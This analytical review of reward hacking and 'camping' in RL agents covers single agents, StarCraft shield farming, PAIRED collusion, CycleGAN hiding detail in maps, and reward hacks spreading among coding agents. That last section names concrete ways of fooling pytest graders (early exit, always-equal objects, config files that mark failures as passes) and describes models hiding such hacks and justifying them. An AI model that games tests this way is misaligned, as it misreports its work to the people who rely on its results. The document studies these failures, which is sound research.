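If Çağatan and Zhao kept these rules, as their scores suggest, the trained models had found one of the best policies under the proxy and were not stuck below a better one. The models may well have never tried a lap, but a lap would not have earned them more proxy reward. This fits the wrong-reward explanation, although camping only ties with the intended behaviour. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, found something similar by adjusting the weights of trained agents while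 keeping the return about the same. In one of the safety gridworlds, this led to a reward-hacking policy.

The tie also affects how to read the remedies that failed:

- Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, still stepped back and forth in Boat Race.
- Finer credit assignment, which compares single actions as well as whole episodes, made no difference in the two other environments where Çağatan and Zhao tried it.
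- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.
- Letting the model see its last 10 steps instead of its last 2 didn't help.
- A small bonus for more random output changed nothing, and a bonus ten times larger made the model incoherent.

Çağatan and Zhao report the tests of prompts and longer histories for an environment called Absent Supervisor. A shortcut there carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the designers want the agent to avoid it either way. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe path. Better exploration can't teach an agent to prefer a path that earns less reward, so these failures are weak evidence about whether exploration helps an agent that is stuck. A better test for Boat Race would add a bonus of, say, 4 points per completed lap. Laps would then earn twice as much as stepping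 back and forth, and a model that still didn't complete them would be stuck.

The study does include one case of a stuck learner. In Island Navigation, the observed reward and the hidden score are the same, and the agent should walk to a goal without falling into the water. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water, because drowning ends the episode and stops the penalty for each step. At 14 billion parameters, in one training run the agent reached the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum, but the other runs did not match it. This is what the stuck-learner explanation predicts, because the reward was right and a larger model sometimes learned to reach the goal. It isn't camping, though, since the agent doesn't stay anywhere.

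### Training dynamics

A learner's path through training can also determine which behaviour it picks up first. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that reward hacking is a "dynamics problem" as well as a problem of badly specified rewards. It is a company blog post that also promotes free credits for running experiments on the company's training platform.

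Prime Intellect trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to write short texts that followed rules such as using no commas. The visible reward was for following the rules. The researchers also secretly rewarded the model for using an arbitrary word like "silver", so that the training signal was

(1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward,

where w is the weight on the secret word. They then changed how hard it was to earn the visible reward and counted the training steps until half of the responses contained the word.

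| How the model earned the visible reward | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the responses had the word |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass only the easiest check | At the maximum from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | At the maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

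The model picked up the secret word fastest when the visible task was impossible and slowest when it could steadily improve at the task. Prime Intellect argues that training reinforces differences between responses, so if every response fails the task, or every response passes it, the secret word is the only difference left to reinforce. For the same reason, banning the letter "v", which rules out "silver", made the problem worse. So many ordinary words contain a "v" that the ban mainly made the visible task harder.

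In a separate experiment with stories about an ancient forest, rare words still spread, but they took longer. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56 percent of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 percent, so with 128 responses per training step it would appear about once every five steps. After 100 steps, it was in 47.7 percent of stories.

These experiments show that training conditions affect how quickly a model learns an exploit, but they are less convincing as evidence that the conditions determine whether it learns one. The model reached the halfway mark in every row of the table, and the slowest run took about twice as long as the fastest. According to the post, the same reward function can lead to hacking or not, but changing how the checks combine changes the reward function. With only one figure per condition, it is also hard to know how much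 of the difference is chance. Finally, the model could usually write "silver" and still follow the rules, whereas a camping agent leaves the task undone.

The argument does help explain how learners get stuck. If a task is so hard that the agent never completes it, any small repeatable reward nearby is the only thing it can learn from. Making the task easier to learn could stop the agent from settling there. This would not help for long with the boat, because circling earns more reward than racing.

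### Do more capable agents camp more?

The opposite predictions about better learners are harder to test than they look, because "better" can mean several things. Suppose a more skilful agent does everything twice as fast, so that the loop takes 5 steps instead of 10 and the finish is 25 steps away instead of 50. For a short-sighted agent (γ = 0.9), the finishing reward needed to beat the loop falls from 104 to 20, so camping becomes less attractive. For a long-sighted agent (γ = 0.99), the reward needed rises from 15.6 to 25, so camping becomes more attractive.

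Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments. They trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four environments: traffic control, Covid policy, blood-sugar management and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases their true reward fell. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size.

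One of the traffic experiments produced camping. The agent controlled cars joining a highway. Its intended task was to keep the average commute short, but its proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars before they could merge, so the many cars already on the highway kept up their speed and the proxy reward stayed high, even though the stopped cars made no progress. This strongly supports the wrong-reward explanation, because the larger networks camped while the smaller ones did the task.

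The result was different in Riverraid, where Pan and colleagues gave the agent a proxy reward for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and usually got higher scores. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game carried on, which earned them a high proxy reward. Pan and colleagues don't link this camping to network size.

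Evidence from 2026 is also mixed. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several comparisons of language models:

- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally hack more, except for GPT models. It had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of programming tasks. Of the successful solutions, 63 percent retrieved a known answer instead of working one out.
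- The ImpossibleBench study also found more hacking in more capable models, except for Claude models.
- The SpecBench study found the opposite, with less hacking overall from more capable models.

These comparisons are less controlled than Pan and colleagues' experiments, because the models differ in training as well as capability. Most of the exploits are also one-off, like looking up an answer, so they are at best indirect evidence about camping.

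More training on a proxy seems to increase hacking, while the effect of general capability seems less clear. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares closely related models to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, and according to Rogero it links such training to higher rates of hacking. Rogero also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 increasingly favoured satisfying the grader over doing what people had asked as training went on.

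Some agents hack even though they know what the designers want. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, seven agents hacked in 57.1 percent of runs and often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. However, the agents may have been unable to score as well honestly.

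Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. Thaman found that models which don't hack on standard tasks may start again on harder versions, and Rogero reports similar results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model has less to gain from an exploit when it can do the task properly, but an exploit may be its only way to score on a task beyond its ability. More capable models could therefore hack less on a fixed set of tasks, but just as much on tasks that get harder as the models improve.

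## The view that a team camps just as one agent does

In the cases so far, a single learner or program made all the choices. There is a simple argument that a team of agents will behave the same way if all its members receive the same reward. We can treat the team as one decision-maker, each of whose moves combines the actions of all the members. If some arrangement of the team keeps earning reward, this decision-maker has the same reason to stay in it as the CoastRunners boat had for staying in its lagoon.

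In Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment, one agent controlled several cars joining a highway, and it camped by stopping them before they could merge. It is harder to tell whether the argument still holds when each car, or each soldier, makes its own decisions.

### Joint actions and shared reward

The formal basis for this view is the *multi-agent Markov decision process*, which Craig Boutilier described in 1996. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. Boutilier's version replaces the single action with a *joint action*, which lists one action for each agent, and gives every agent the same reward. Finding the best joint policy is then an ordinary single-agent problem with more possible actions.

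The standard equation for the value of an action carries over unchanged. *Weighted QMIX* (2020), a paper on training teams of agents, uses it in a form equivalent to

Q*(s, u) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, u′)],

where s is the current state, u is the joint action, r is the shared reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all joint actions u′ that the team could take next. E stands for the average over chance events. Q* is the return that the team can expect if it plays u now and plays as well as possible afterwards. For a single agent, u is just one action and the equation is the same.

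The earlier comparison between looping and finishing therefore also applies to a team. If looping has the higher discounted value, the best joint policy is to loop. That policy is also an equilibrium, because all the agents receive the same reward. An agent could gain by changing its own policy only if the change raised the whole team's return, and no change can improve on the best joint policy.

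All this assumes that either a central controller chooses the joint action or the agents coordinate perfectly. *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes centralised methods as learning a single policy that directly produces all the agents' actions. Under perfect coordination, each agent knows the state and plays its part in the same best joint action. Coordination can fail even among agents that want the same thing, for example if two joint actions are equally good and the agents pick different ones.

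Central control soon becomes impractical as a team grows. If each soldier in a battle can move in four directions, stop, or attack any one enemy, three soldiers facing five enemies have 10 actions each, or 1,000 joint actions. Eight soldiers facing eight enemies have more than 800 million joint actions.

Researchers get around this by learning a value for the whole team that splits into a value for each agent. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one such method, QMIX. QMIX combines the agents' separate values so that raising any one of them never lowers the team's value. Each agent can then pick the action with its own highest value, and together these actions form the joint action with the highest estimated team value. The three soldiers each compare 10 actions, instead of comparing all 1,000 combinations.

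A team trained with QMIX acts like a single decision-maker, but one that can't consider every plan. QMIX cannot represent a situation in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates are doing at that same moment, such as when it should fire only if nobody else does.

Treating a team as one agent also has a limit in theory. Skalse and colleagues' theorem that almost every proxy ranks some pair of policies wrongly covers a centrally controlled team, but it does not automatically cover agents that choose independently. If two agents have two actions each, a central controller can give the four joint actions any probabilities that add up to 1 in any given state, so it has three numbers to set. Two independent agents have only one number each. A small change to a central policy can make one agent's choice depend on the other's, which independent agents can't copy, so their policies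 do not contain the open set that the theorem requires. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a proxy could be hackable by a central controller but safe with independent agents.

### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

The best-known case of a team farming a proxy comes from the strategy game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark of 14 small battles. Each agent controls one unit, such as a soldier, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy army with hand-written rules. The agents win if they kill every enemy within a time limit, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The intended task is to win as many battles as possible.

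SMAC nearly meets the conditions for treating a team as one decision-maker. During training, the learning algorithm has access to the state of the whole battlefield, and all the agents use copies of the same neural network. During a battle, however, each agent sees only what is within 9 units of distance and cannot tell whether a missing teammate is dead or just far away.

The team receives a shared reward at every step. The basic scheme appears in *QMIX* (2018), the paper that introduced the training method, and Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, spell it out for SMAC's default settings:

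- 1 point for each point of health or shields that the team removes from an enemy
- 10 points for each enemy killed
- 200 points for winning the battle

SMAC then divides the total by the sum of all the enemies' health and shields plus the possible bonuses, and multiplies by 20. A perfect game should therefore score 20.

The flaw lies in the shields of the Protoss, one of the game's three races. An attacker has to remove a Protoss unit's shields before it can damage the unit's health. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022), which adapts SMAC so that two learning teams can fight each other, lists 100 health points and 50 shield points for a zealot, which fights at close range, and 80 of each for a stalker. If a unit avoids damage for a while, its shields grow back, and the attacking team can earn points for removing them again.

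In a statement for Dharna and colleagues, Mikayel Samvelyan writes that the agents learned to do this. When they had the chance to kill Protoss units, he says, they would instead "allow these units to recover their shields, then inflict damage again, in a cycle". If the team continues until time runs out, this meets all the conditions for camping, because the units stay in a small set of joint configurations, the shields provide a repeatable reward, and the team never wins the battle.

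Farming shields takes some restraint from the whole team, because if one agent keeps shooting at an enemy, the enemy's shields can't recover or the enemy dies. SMAC's design may have made that restraint easier. In the normal game, an idle unit automatically fires back when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues turned this off for the agents' units so that the agents would have to discover tactics themselves. An agent can therefore hold its fire even when its unit is under attack.

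### When farming is worth more than winning

A small calculation shows why maximising the reward need not force a team to neutralise every enemy unit, although *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* claims that it does. The figures for the battle are illustrative, and only the reward terms and the discount factor come from SMAC.

Suppose the team has brought n enemies to within one hit of death. If it holds its fire, each enemy regains 50 shield points over a cycle of 60 steps. The team then removes those points and is back where it started. In SMAClite, a simplified copy of SMAC, each step represents half a second, so a cycle would last 30 seconds. With SMAC's discount factor of 0.99, farming forever is worth

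50n × 0.99⁶⁰ / (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) ≈ 60.4n.

Killing all the enemies now is worth 200 + 10n, ignoring the few points for the last bit of damage.

| Enemies | Value of farming forever | Value of finishing now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 210 |
| 2 | 121 | 220 |
| 3 | 181 | 230 |
| 4 | 242 | 240 |
| 5 | 302 | 250 |
| 8 | 483 | 280 |

Farming is worth more than finishing when there are four or more enemies, because each extra enemy adds 60 points to the value of farming but only 10 to the value of finishing. The number of agents on the team is not part of the calculation. The shields grow back at the same rate whether three agents or one central controller is waiting to shoot them, as we should expect if a team camps for the same reason as a single agent.

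With four enemies the difference is less than 2 points, so small changes can reverse the result. The example also ignores that the enemies fight back. If they had a 10 percent chance in each cycle of destroying the team before it collected the points, farming would be worth more only with six or more enemies.

With three enemies, finishing is the better policy, but a team could still get stuck farming shields. Farming all three enemies is worth 181 points, killing one and farming the other two is worth 131, and killing two and farming the last is worth 80. Killing all three is worth 230, because only that earns the 200 points for winning. If a learner changed its behaviour one kill at a time, its return would fall twice before it rose. Both explanations for camping can therefore apply to shield farming. Against four or more enemies, camping earns more reward than finishing, while against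 two or three, a team that camps would have to be stuck. Samvelyan says the behaviour maximised the agents' reward, which fits the wrong-reward explanation, but he doesn't say how many enemies they were facing.

Small penalties can also determine whether farming is worthwhile. Battle is a team combat game in the MAgent2 collection, documented by the Farama Foundation. Its fighters also recover over time and earn a reward for each hit. A fighter has 10 health points, loses 2 when an opponent hits it, and regains 0.1 per turn, so an opponent could hit it every 20 turns without killing it. By default, hitting an opponent earns 0.2, but each attack carries a penalty of 0.1 and each turn a penalty of 0.005. If these amounts simply add up, farming with one hit every 20 turns earns 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 points over those turns. Battle rewards each agent for its own performance, so a team has no shared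 return to maximise, but a similar penalty would make farming less rewarding in SMAC too.

### Farming first and winning later

SMAC battles have a step limit. D4MARL's *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)*, a guide to the benchmark's battles, gives it as 150 steps for a battle of two agents against one enemy. In the example above, 150 steps would allow two full cycles of farming.

As in the earlier loop example, the time limit makes it best to farm first and win at the end. With five enemies and no discounting, finishing immediately earns 250 points, farming for two cycles without ever finishing earns 500, and farming for two cycles and then finishing earns 750.

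A team that farms shields, letting them recover so it can damage them again, isn't camping in the strict sense if it still completes the task, but it is following the same incentive. Five zealots have 750 points of health and shields between them, and the bonuses for killing them and winning come to 250. A team that beats them without letting any shields recover therefore earns 1,000 points, which SMAC scales to 20. Two cycles of farming raise the total to 1,500 points, or 30 after scaling. The win rate doesn't reveal the farming, because both teams win every battle.

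The plan depends on the team correctly judging how much time is left. The observations that Samvelyan and colleagues describe do not include a clock, although the agents' networks have memory and might learn to estimate the time. A team that waited too long would lose the battle despite a high score, and its farming would then be camping in the full sense.

Michalski and colleagues confirm that a team's total reward can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. So *QMIX* is wrong to say that the scaling ensures a maximum of 20, at least for battles in which enemies recover. But a score above 20 does not prove that a team is farming. In one SMAC battle, three stalkers face five zealots, which are strong against them. Samvelyan and colleagues say that the stalkers can win only by *kiting* (making the enemies chase them while staying out of reach) and killing the zealots one at a time.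 This takes at least 100 steps. A zealot that takes a few hits early on may have time to recover while the stalkers fight the others, so even a team trying to win quickly could earn some points twice.

The published win rates don't establish how common farming was either. Agents trained with QMIX won more than 95 percent of their test games in all five battles that Samvelyan and colleagues class as easy. In one of these battles, three stalkers and five zealots fight an identical army, so the agents usually beat enemies with shields. In the games they won, the agents can't have farmed until time ran out, but they could have farmed for a while before winning.

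Dharna and colleagues say that the team behind SMAC patched the shield exploit, but they don't say how. Four years after the benchmark came out, Michalski and colleagues described its default reward as still counting every shield point removed, so the incentive to farm shields remained unless the patch removed it some other way.

### Letting the built-in AI fight

Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers behind SMAC, described to Dharna and colleagues a different exploit, from experiments without reward shaping. Rewards were going up, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to defeat their opponents. When they looked at the units' behavior, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the learning software controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", then took back control of the units and fought the battle.

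The researchers fixed this by changing how the software handled the boundary, so the built-in AI could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues class the case as an exploit of the environment, but say it would have counted as reward hacking if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving.

Whether this is camping depends on what the agents were supposed to do. If the task was to defeat the enemy, the built-in AI did it for them. But the researchers wanted the agents to learn to control the units, which they didn't do. Camping also requires staying in a small set of joint configurations, and Foerster doesn't say where the units went after the built-in AI took over. The clearest difference from shield farming is that nothing in his account suggests the team could collect a reward repeatedly within one battle. If the agents were rewarded only for winning, each battle gave them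 at most one reward, as in the NetHack case where a hallucinating agent appeared to find the Oracle.

The case gives some support to the view that teams behave like single agents, since a single controller could have marched all the units over the same boundary. But according to Dharna and colleagues, winning as intended required the agents to control their units precisely and coordinate with each other, both of which are harder than leaving the combat area. Because the exploit needed so little coordination, it is weak evidence about whether a team can act as one decision-maker when coordination is difficult.

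### The missing single-agent comparison

Shield farming is the stronger of the two cases because its cause is so similar to the one in CoastRunners. In both, the source of the reward came back, and the learner collected it again instead of winning. The targets reappear and the shields regenerate regardless of how many agents are collecting the points.

The evidence that the team behaved like a single agent is much weaker. Samvelyan's account is a recollection, with no published figures for how often the agents farmed, in which battles, or how much reward they gained, and no comparison with a single agent in the same battle. If the researchers trained those agents as their 2019 paper describes, with one shared network and a learning algorithm that had access to all the information, the team was already close to being one learner, which makes this an easy test of the view. Agents trained separately,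 with different networks, would be a harder test.

SMAC's results show that the way a team learns can matter a great deal. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested *independent Q-learning*, in which each agent learns its own values and none are learned for the team as a whole. It did poorly in four of the five easy battles, where QMIX won almost every time. But it easily found a winning strategy in a harder battle with large armies on both sides, while the other methods struggled. These results measure win rates, not camping, but they show that agents with the same reward don't always reach the policy that a single decision-maker would choose.

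A direct test would compare three kinds of team in the same battle with the same reward. In the first, a central controller would choose every unit's action. In the second, separate agents would each see the whole battlefield, and in the third, they would each see only their surroundings. The researchers would count how many regenerated shield points each team removed per game. If a team camps just as one agent does, the first two teams should remove about the same number once both have learned to play well. The third might remove fewer, but only because its agents found it harder to coordinate. A large difference between the first two would suggest that dividing the decisions among several agents itself changes how much a team camps.

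## The view that several agents bring new ways to camp

The StarCraft team that farmed shields earned its points from the enemy, and a single controller could have earned them the same way. Other scores depend on how the agents relate to each other, such as how far one outperforms another. According to the opposing view, agents with such a score can settle into high-scoring arrangements that no single agent could produce. For example, one agent might always beat a second because a third keeps sabotaging the second.

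### How PAIRED works

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, a method for generating training levels automatically. An agent that trains on one kind of level often fails on others, so it needs variety, but random levels rarely contain interesting structures. Rewarding a program for building levels that the agent fails doesn't work well either, because the program can wall off the goal.

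PAIRED uses three learners. The *protagonist* is the agent that the researchers want to train, the *antagonist* is a second agent that plays the same levels, and the *level designer* is a program that builds them. Each round has four steps:

1. The level designer builds a level, for example by placing the start, the goal and the walls of a maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play it separately.
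3. PAIRED calculates the *regret*, which is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's return.
4. The level designer and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

Regret usually means the gap between the return from a decision and the return the best possible decision would have produced. Since nobody knows the best possible return on a new level, PAIRED uses the antagonist's return instead, which makes its regret score a proxy.

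| What the agents face | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maze with the goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A level that both have mastered | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A fair level slightly beyond the protagonist | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| An easy task for the antagonist, an impossible one for the protagonist | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The level designer gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. It gets a reward of 1 for the fair level until the protagonist can solve it too, and then it has to build something harder. In the maze experiments, this produced steadily more complex levels. On a hand-made test maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 40 percent of trials. Agents trained against a designer rewarded only for their failures succeeded in 10 percent, and agents trained on random mazes never succeeded.

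In the last row of the table, the level designer earns ten times as much as it does for the fair level, but the protagonist learns nothing from an impossible task. The gap never closes, so the designer can collect the same reward in every round. A regret of 10 could also come from a fair level that the protagonist hasn't learned yet, so useful training and sabotage can produce the same score. In the maze experiments, the designer could not give the agents different tasks because it finished each maze before either of them played it.

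The regret score can also be inflated without any cooperation. Each agent plays a level several times, and PAIRED subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. Suppose a level randomly gives 10 or 0 with equal odds, and each agent plays it four times. The antagonist's best return will average about 9.4 and the protagonist's average return will be about 5, so the regret will be about 4.4 even though the agents are equally good. A level designer could in principle camp on levels like this, although Dennis and colleagues don't report that it happened.

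### A level designer that seemed to tell the agents apart

Dharna and colleagues describe a robotics version of PAIRED in which training failed. The level designer applied forces during each episode by changing the resistance of a joint while the agent was moving. The designer appeared to distinguish between the two agents, pushing noticeably harder against the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This is *collusion*, in which agents meant to test each other act together to raise a score.

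Dharna and colleagues did not establish how the level designer told the agents apart. They suggest that the two agents may have started to visit different states, such as different postures or positions, so the current state revealed which agent was playing. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states the designer could recognise. There is no direct evidence for either idea, and the account gives no figures.

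Dennis and colleagues reported success with a similar experiment in their original paper. The level designer added a twisting force to each joint of a simulated one-legged hopper at every time step. A designer rewarded only for the agent's failures drove the agent's reward to zero once the designer reached full strength. PAIRED's designer kept the task feasible, and its protagonists coped better with unfamiliar weights and friction. A designer that acts during the episode therefore doesn't always collude. Dharna and colleagues don't say how the failed version differed from the hopper experiment, so it is hard to tell why the results were different.

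The failed version may have been a case of camping. Dharna and colleagues say that the training did not work and that the level designer's behaviour widened the gap between the two agents' scores, but they don't say whether the learners settled into a small set of joint configurations and kept earning reward there, which camping requires.

Dharna and colleagues also describe a case of collusion outside reinforcement learning. CycleGAN learns to translate images from one style to another and back. In 2017 Chu and colleagues trained it to turn aerial photographs into maps and then recover the original photographs. A map has too little detail for this, so the system learned to hide the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people couldn't see. In one example it restored black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looked plain grey. One part of the system hides the detail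 and another recovers it, so neither could have done this alone.

### Failures that need more than one optimiser

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming for it. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends it to systems with several optimisers and lists five kinds of failure. In one, coordination failure, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In three others, an opponent exploits a victim's model of the world, feeds the victim false or selected evidence, or takes control of the system the victim runs on.

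The remaining kind, *accidental steering*, is the most relevant to camping because it doesn't require an opponent. Several agents each push a system by a safe amount, but together they push it too far. In one of Manheim's models, each agent's metric is its own contribution, while the real goal depends on the total, improving up to a threshold and worsening beyond it.

Suppose the threshold is 10 and each agent contributes 3. Three agents contribute 9, which is good for everyone. A fourth raises the total to 12, which is harmful, but every agent's own metric is still 3. If the agents can keep collecting that 3, they are camping on it together. Testing any one agent alone would not reveal the problem, because a contribution of 3 is harmless by itself.

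Manheim's example is overfishing. Each group of fishers sees only its local catch, and the fish population collapses once the total catch passes some level. This kind of camping would end by itself, because the catches would collapse too.

Manheim's list doesn't cover PAIRED's collusion. He says his examples mostly involve two parties or several individually benign agents, and leave out agents that coordinate to manipulate a system. His models also assume that the agents optimise without explicit coordination.

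### Reward hacking that spreads between coding agents

The most detailed evidence on several agents comes from Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained some language models to cheat on programming tests and measured whether other models learned to cheat from them.

The models wrote Python programs, and pytest, a standard testing tool, checked them. This grader was leaky because it ran the submitted code and loaded any extra files submitted with it. A submission could make the test process quit early and report success, return an object that counts as equal to every answer, or add a configuration file that reports failed tests as passes. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of these tricks, passed the leaky grader and failed a stricter one. They checked 400 of these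 cases by hand and confirmed all of them.

They trained the cheating models, or *sources*, in three stages:

- The models read about 47,000 synthetic documents that described the tricks and called them misaligned.
- They then trained on 50,000 ordinary conversations, from which the researchers had removed any mention of reward hacking.
- Finally, they had 500 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,461 hard programming problems, mainly rewarded for passing the leaky grader.

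All four models trained this way began to hack, although their instructions during reinforcement learning never mentioned hacking. Hu and colleagues used two of them as sources. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added the configuration file, and Gemma-3-12B mostly made the tests quit early.

They then tested 14 models that had not had this training. Before solving a new problem, each model read 3, 5 or 10 of a source's passing solutions to other problems, with a note that each solution had passed the automated grader. The table gives the percentage of these models' submissions that were hacks after they had read 10 solutions.

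| Model reading the solutions | Configuration-file source (%) | Early-exit source (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Six other open models | Below 1 | Below 1 |

Small open models had therefore passed a hack on to much stronger ones. Hu and colleagues think the configuration file spread more easily because it looks like useful test equipment, whereas a bare command to quit has no obvious connection to the problem. With sources that had only the documents or only the reinforcement learning, the rate was zero in most cases and never above 2.1 percent.

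The hacks also spread in other ways:

- **Feedback:** When a reader's first attempt failed, it could see the test results and try again. GPT-5.5, which had hardly hacked at all, now hacked on up to 29.5 percent of the problems it had first failed.
- **Shared memory:** When a source and another model worked on the same problems and kept a common record of their submissions, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 28.7 percent of its own submissions.
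- **Plans:** The sources also wrote plans in ordinary language for other models to implement. With one attempt each, the models following the Qwen source's plans hacked on between 0.2 and 16 percent of problems. When both sides could revise after a failure, the highest rate was 40.9 percent, though more attempts also meant more chances to hack. With an ordinary planner, the rate never exceeded 1 percent.

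### Who gets the work, and which solution wins

Hacking also changed how a team assigned its work. In one experiment, a model acting as manager gave each task to one of four coders after seeing each coder's past submissions and pass rate. Several managers chose the source more often than they chose an ordinary version of the same model in the same position. This continued when Hu and colleagues removed all information about cost and model size and told the managers only to get as many problems solved correctly as possible. The leaky grader had given the source a better record than it deserved, though the managers did not hack anything.

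In another experiment, a source and three ordinary coders solved the same problem, and another model wrote the team's final answer after seeing all four solutions and their test results. Hu and colleagues found that when the source and at least one ordinary coder had passed, fewer than 1 percent of final answers were hacks, whichever model wrote them. When only the source had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a hack in 23.1 percent of cases with the Qwen source and 42.7 percent with the Gemma source. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 34.5 and 12.8 percent of cases, respectively, while most of the other models submitted few hacks or none.

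Hu and colleagues found that code review reduced hacking by coders following the Qwen source's plans. Asking a coder to check whether its own program really solved the problem reduced hacking for every model, but most still hacked sometimes. A separate reviewer blocked most hacks, although most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that a submission had passed the tests. When the reviewer could send work back with comments, every reviewer reduced the number of hacks in the final answers, several to zero or close to it. But even these reviewers rejected some genuine solutions.

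### A lasting camp or a single exploit?

Each of these hacks earns one pass on one problem. As with the NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle, continuing after that earns no further reward. But the same trick works on the next problem, so a team that keeps receiving new problems can earn the reward repeatedly.

Hu and colleagues tested whether a hack lasts by building chains of six coders that all used the same model. Only the first coder saw the source's solutions, and each later one saw passing solutions from the coder before it. On the full set of problems, genuine solutions generally diluted the hacks as the chain went on, but on problems that a model usually failed, some chains kept hacking long after the source's solutions were out of view.

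They explain the difference with a *propagation factor*. Suppose a small fraction x of the shared solutions are hacks and each coder reads k of them. The chance that a coder sees a hack is then about kx. If seeing one leads it to hack with probability θ, it hacks with probability kxθ. To find the fraction of hacks among the passing solutions that it shares, we divide by u, its chance of passing when it has seen no hacks. The fraction therefore changes by a factor of about

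R = kθ / u

from one coder to the next. Hacks die out from a low level if R is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Suppose coders read five solutions and θ is 0.1. If they pass 80 percent of problems without hacking, R is 0.63. If they pass only 20 percent, R is 2.5, because there are fewer genuine solutions to dilute the hacks.

Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.4 (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when the hacked code contained comments justifying the trick. Without such comments, R was below 1. Another language model's ratings showed the justifications becoming more common and more persuasive along the chain. Later coders also hid the command to quit inside normal-looking code. Qwen3-235B hacked in 87.1 percent of its submissions after reading solutions from the end of one of these chains, compared with 15.6 percent after reading solutions from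 the original Gemma source.

Gemini's chains on hard problems come close to the definition of camping. The coders kept returning to one trick that passed the tests without solving the problems. Across the full set of problems, an exploit usually spread for a while and then faded. However, each chain had only six coders, and none of them received any reward or training during it. Passing the grader only determined which solutions the next coder saw, so the process was closer to an evolutionary search than to an agent learning from reward to repeat an exploit.

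This kind of camping also depends on what the team shares. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues mixed genuine solutions from elsewhere into the shared pool. When about 69 percent of the candidate solutions came from outside, all three chains had stopped sharing hacks by the third coder.

### Is a colluding group just a larger optimiser?

Someone who thinks that teams camp just as single agents do could reply that collusion is ordinary reward hacking by a bigger unit. PAIRED's level designer and antagonist receive the same reward, so we can treat them as one decision-maker. Dennis and colleagues' proof that PAIRED trains a good protagonist treats the pair as one player in a two-player game, and assumes that it responds to the protagonist as well as it jointly can. The pair earns 10 by sabotage and 1 by building a fair level, so sabotage is the best policy under the proxy. The proof doesn't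 rule out sabotage in the robotics version because it assumes that the protagonist and antagonist face the same conditions.

The same reply works well for CycleGAN, because the parts that wrote and read the hidden pattern were trained together to reduce the same error. It also applies to much of accidental steering, since Manheim himself writes that this failure resembles the single-agent kind and "differs only in that agents do not anticipate the actions of other agents." One agent with four times the reach could cross the same threshold. Even the chains of coders used copies of one model, so they might behave much like a single model reading its own earlier work.

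The claim that no single agent could produce these configurations is too strong. A single controller playing both the level designer and the antagonist would probably find the sabotage more easily, because it would know which agent it was facing.

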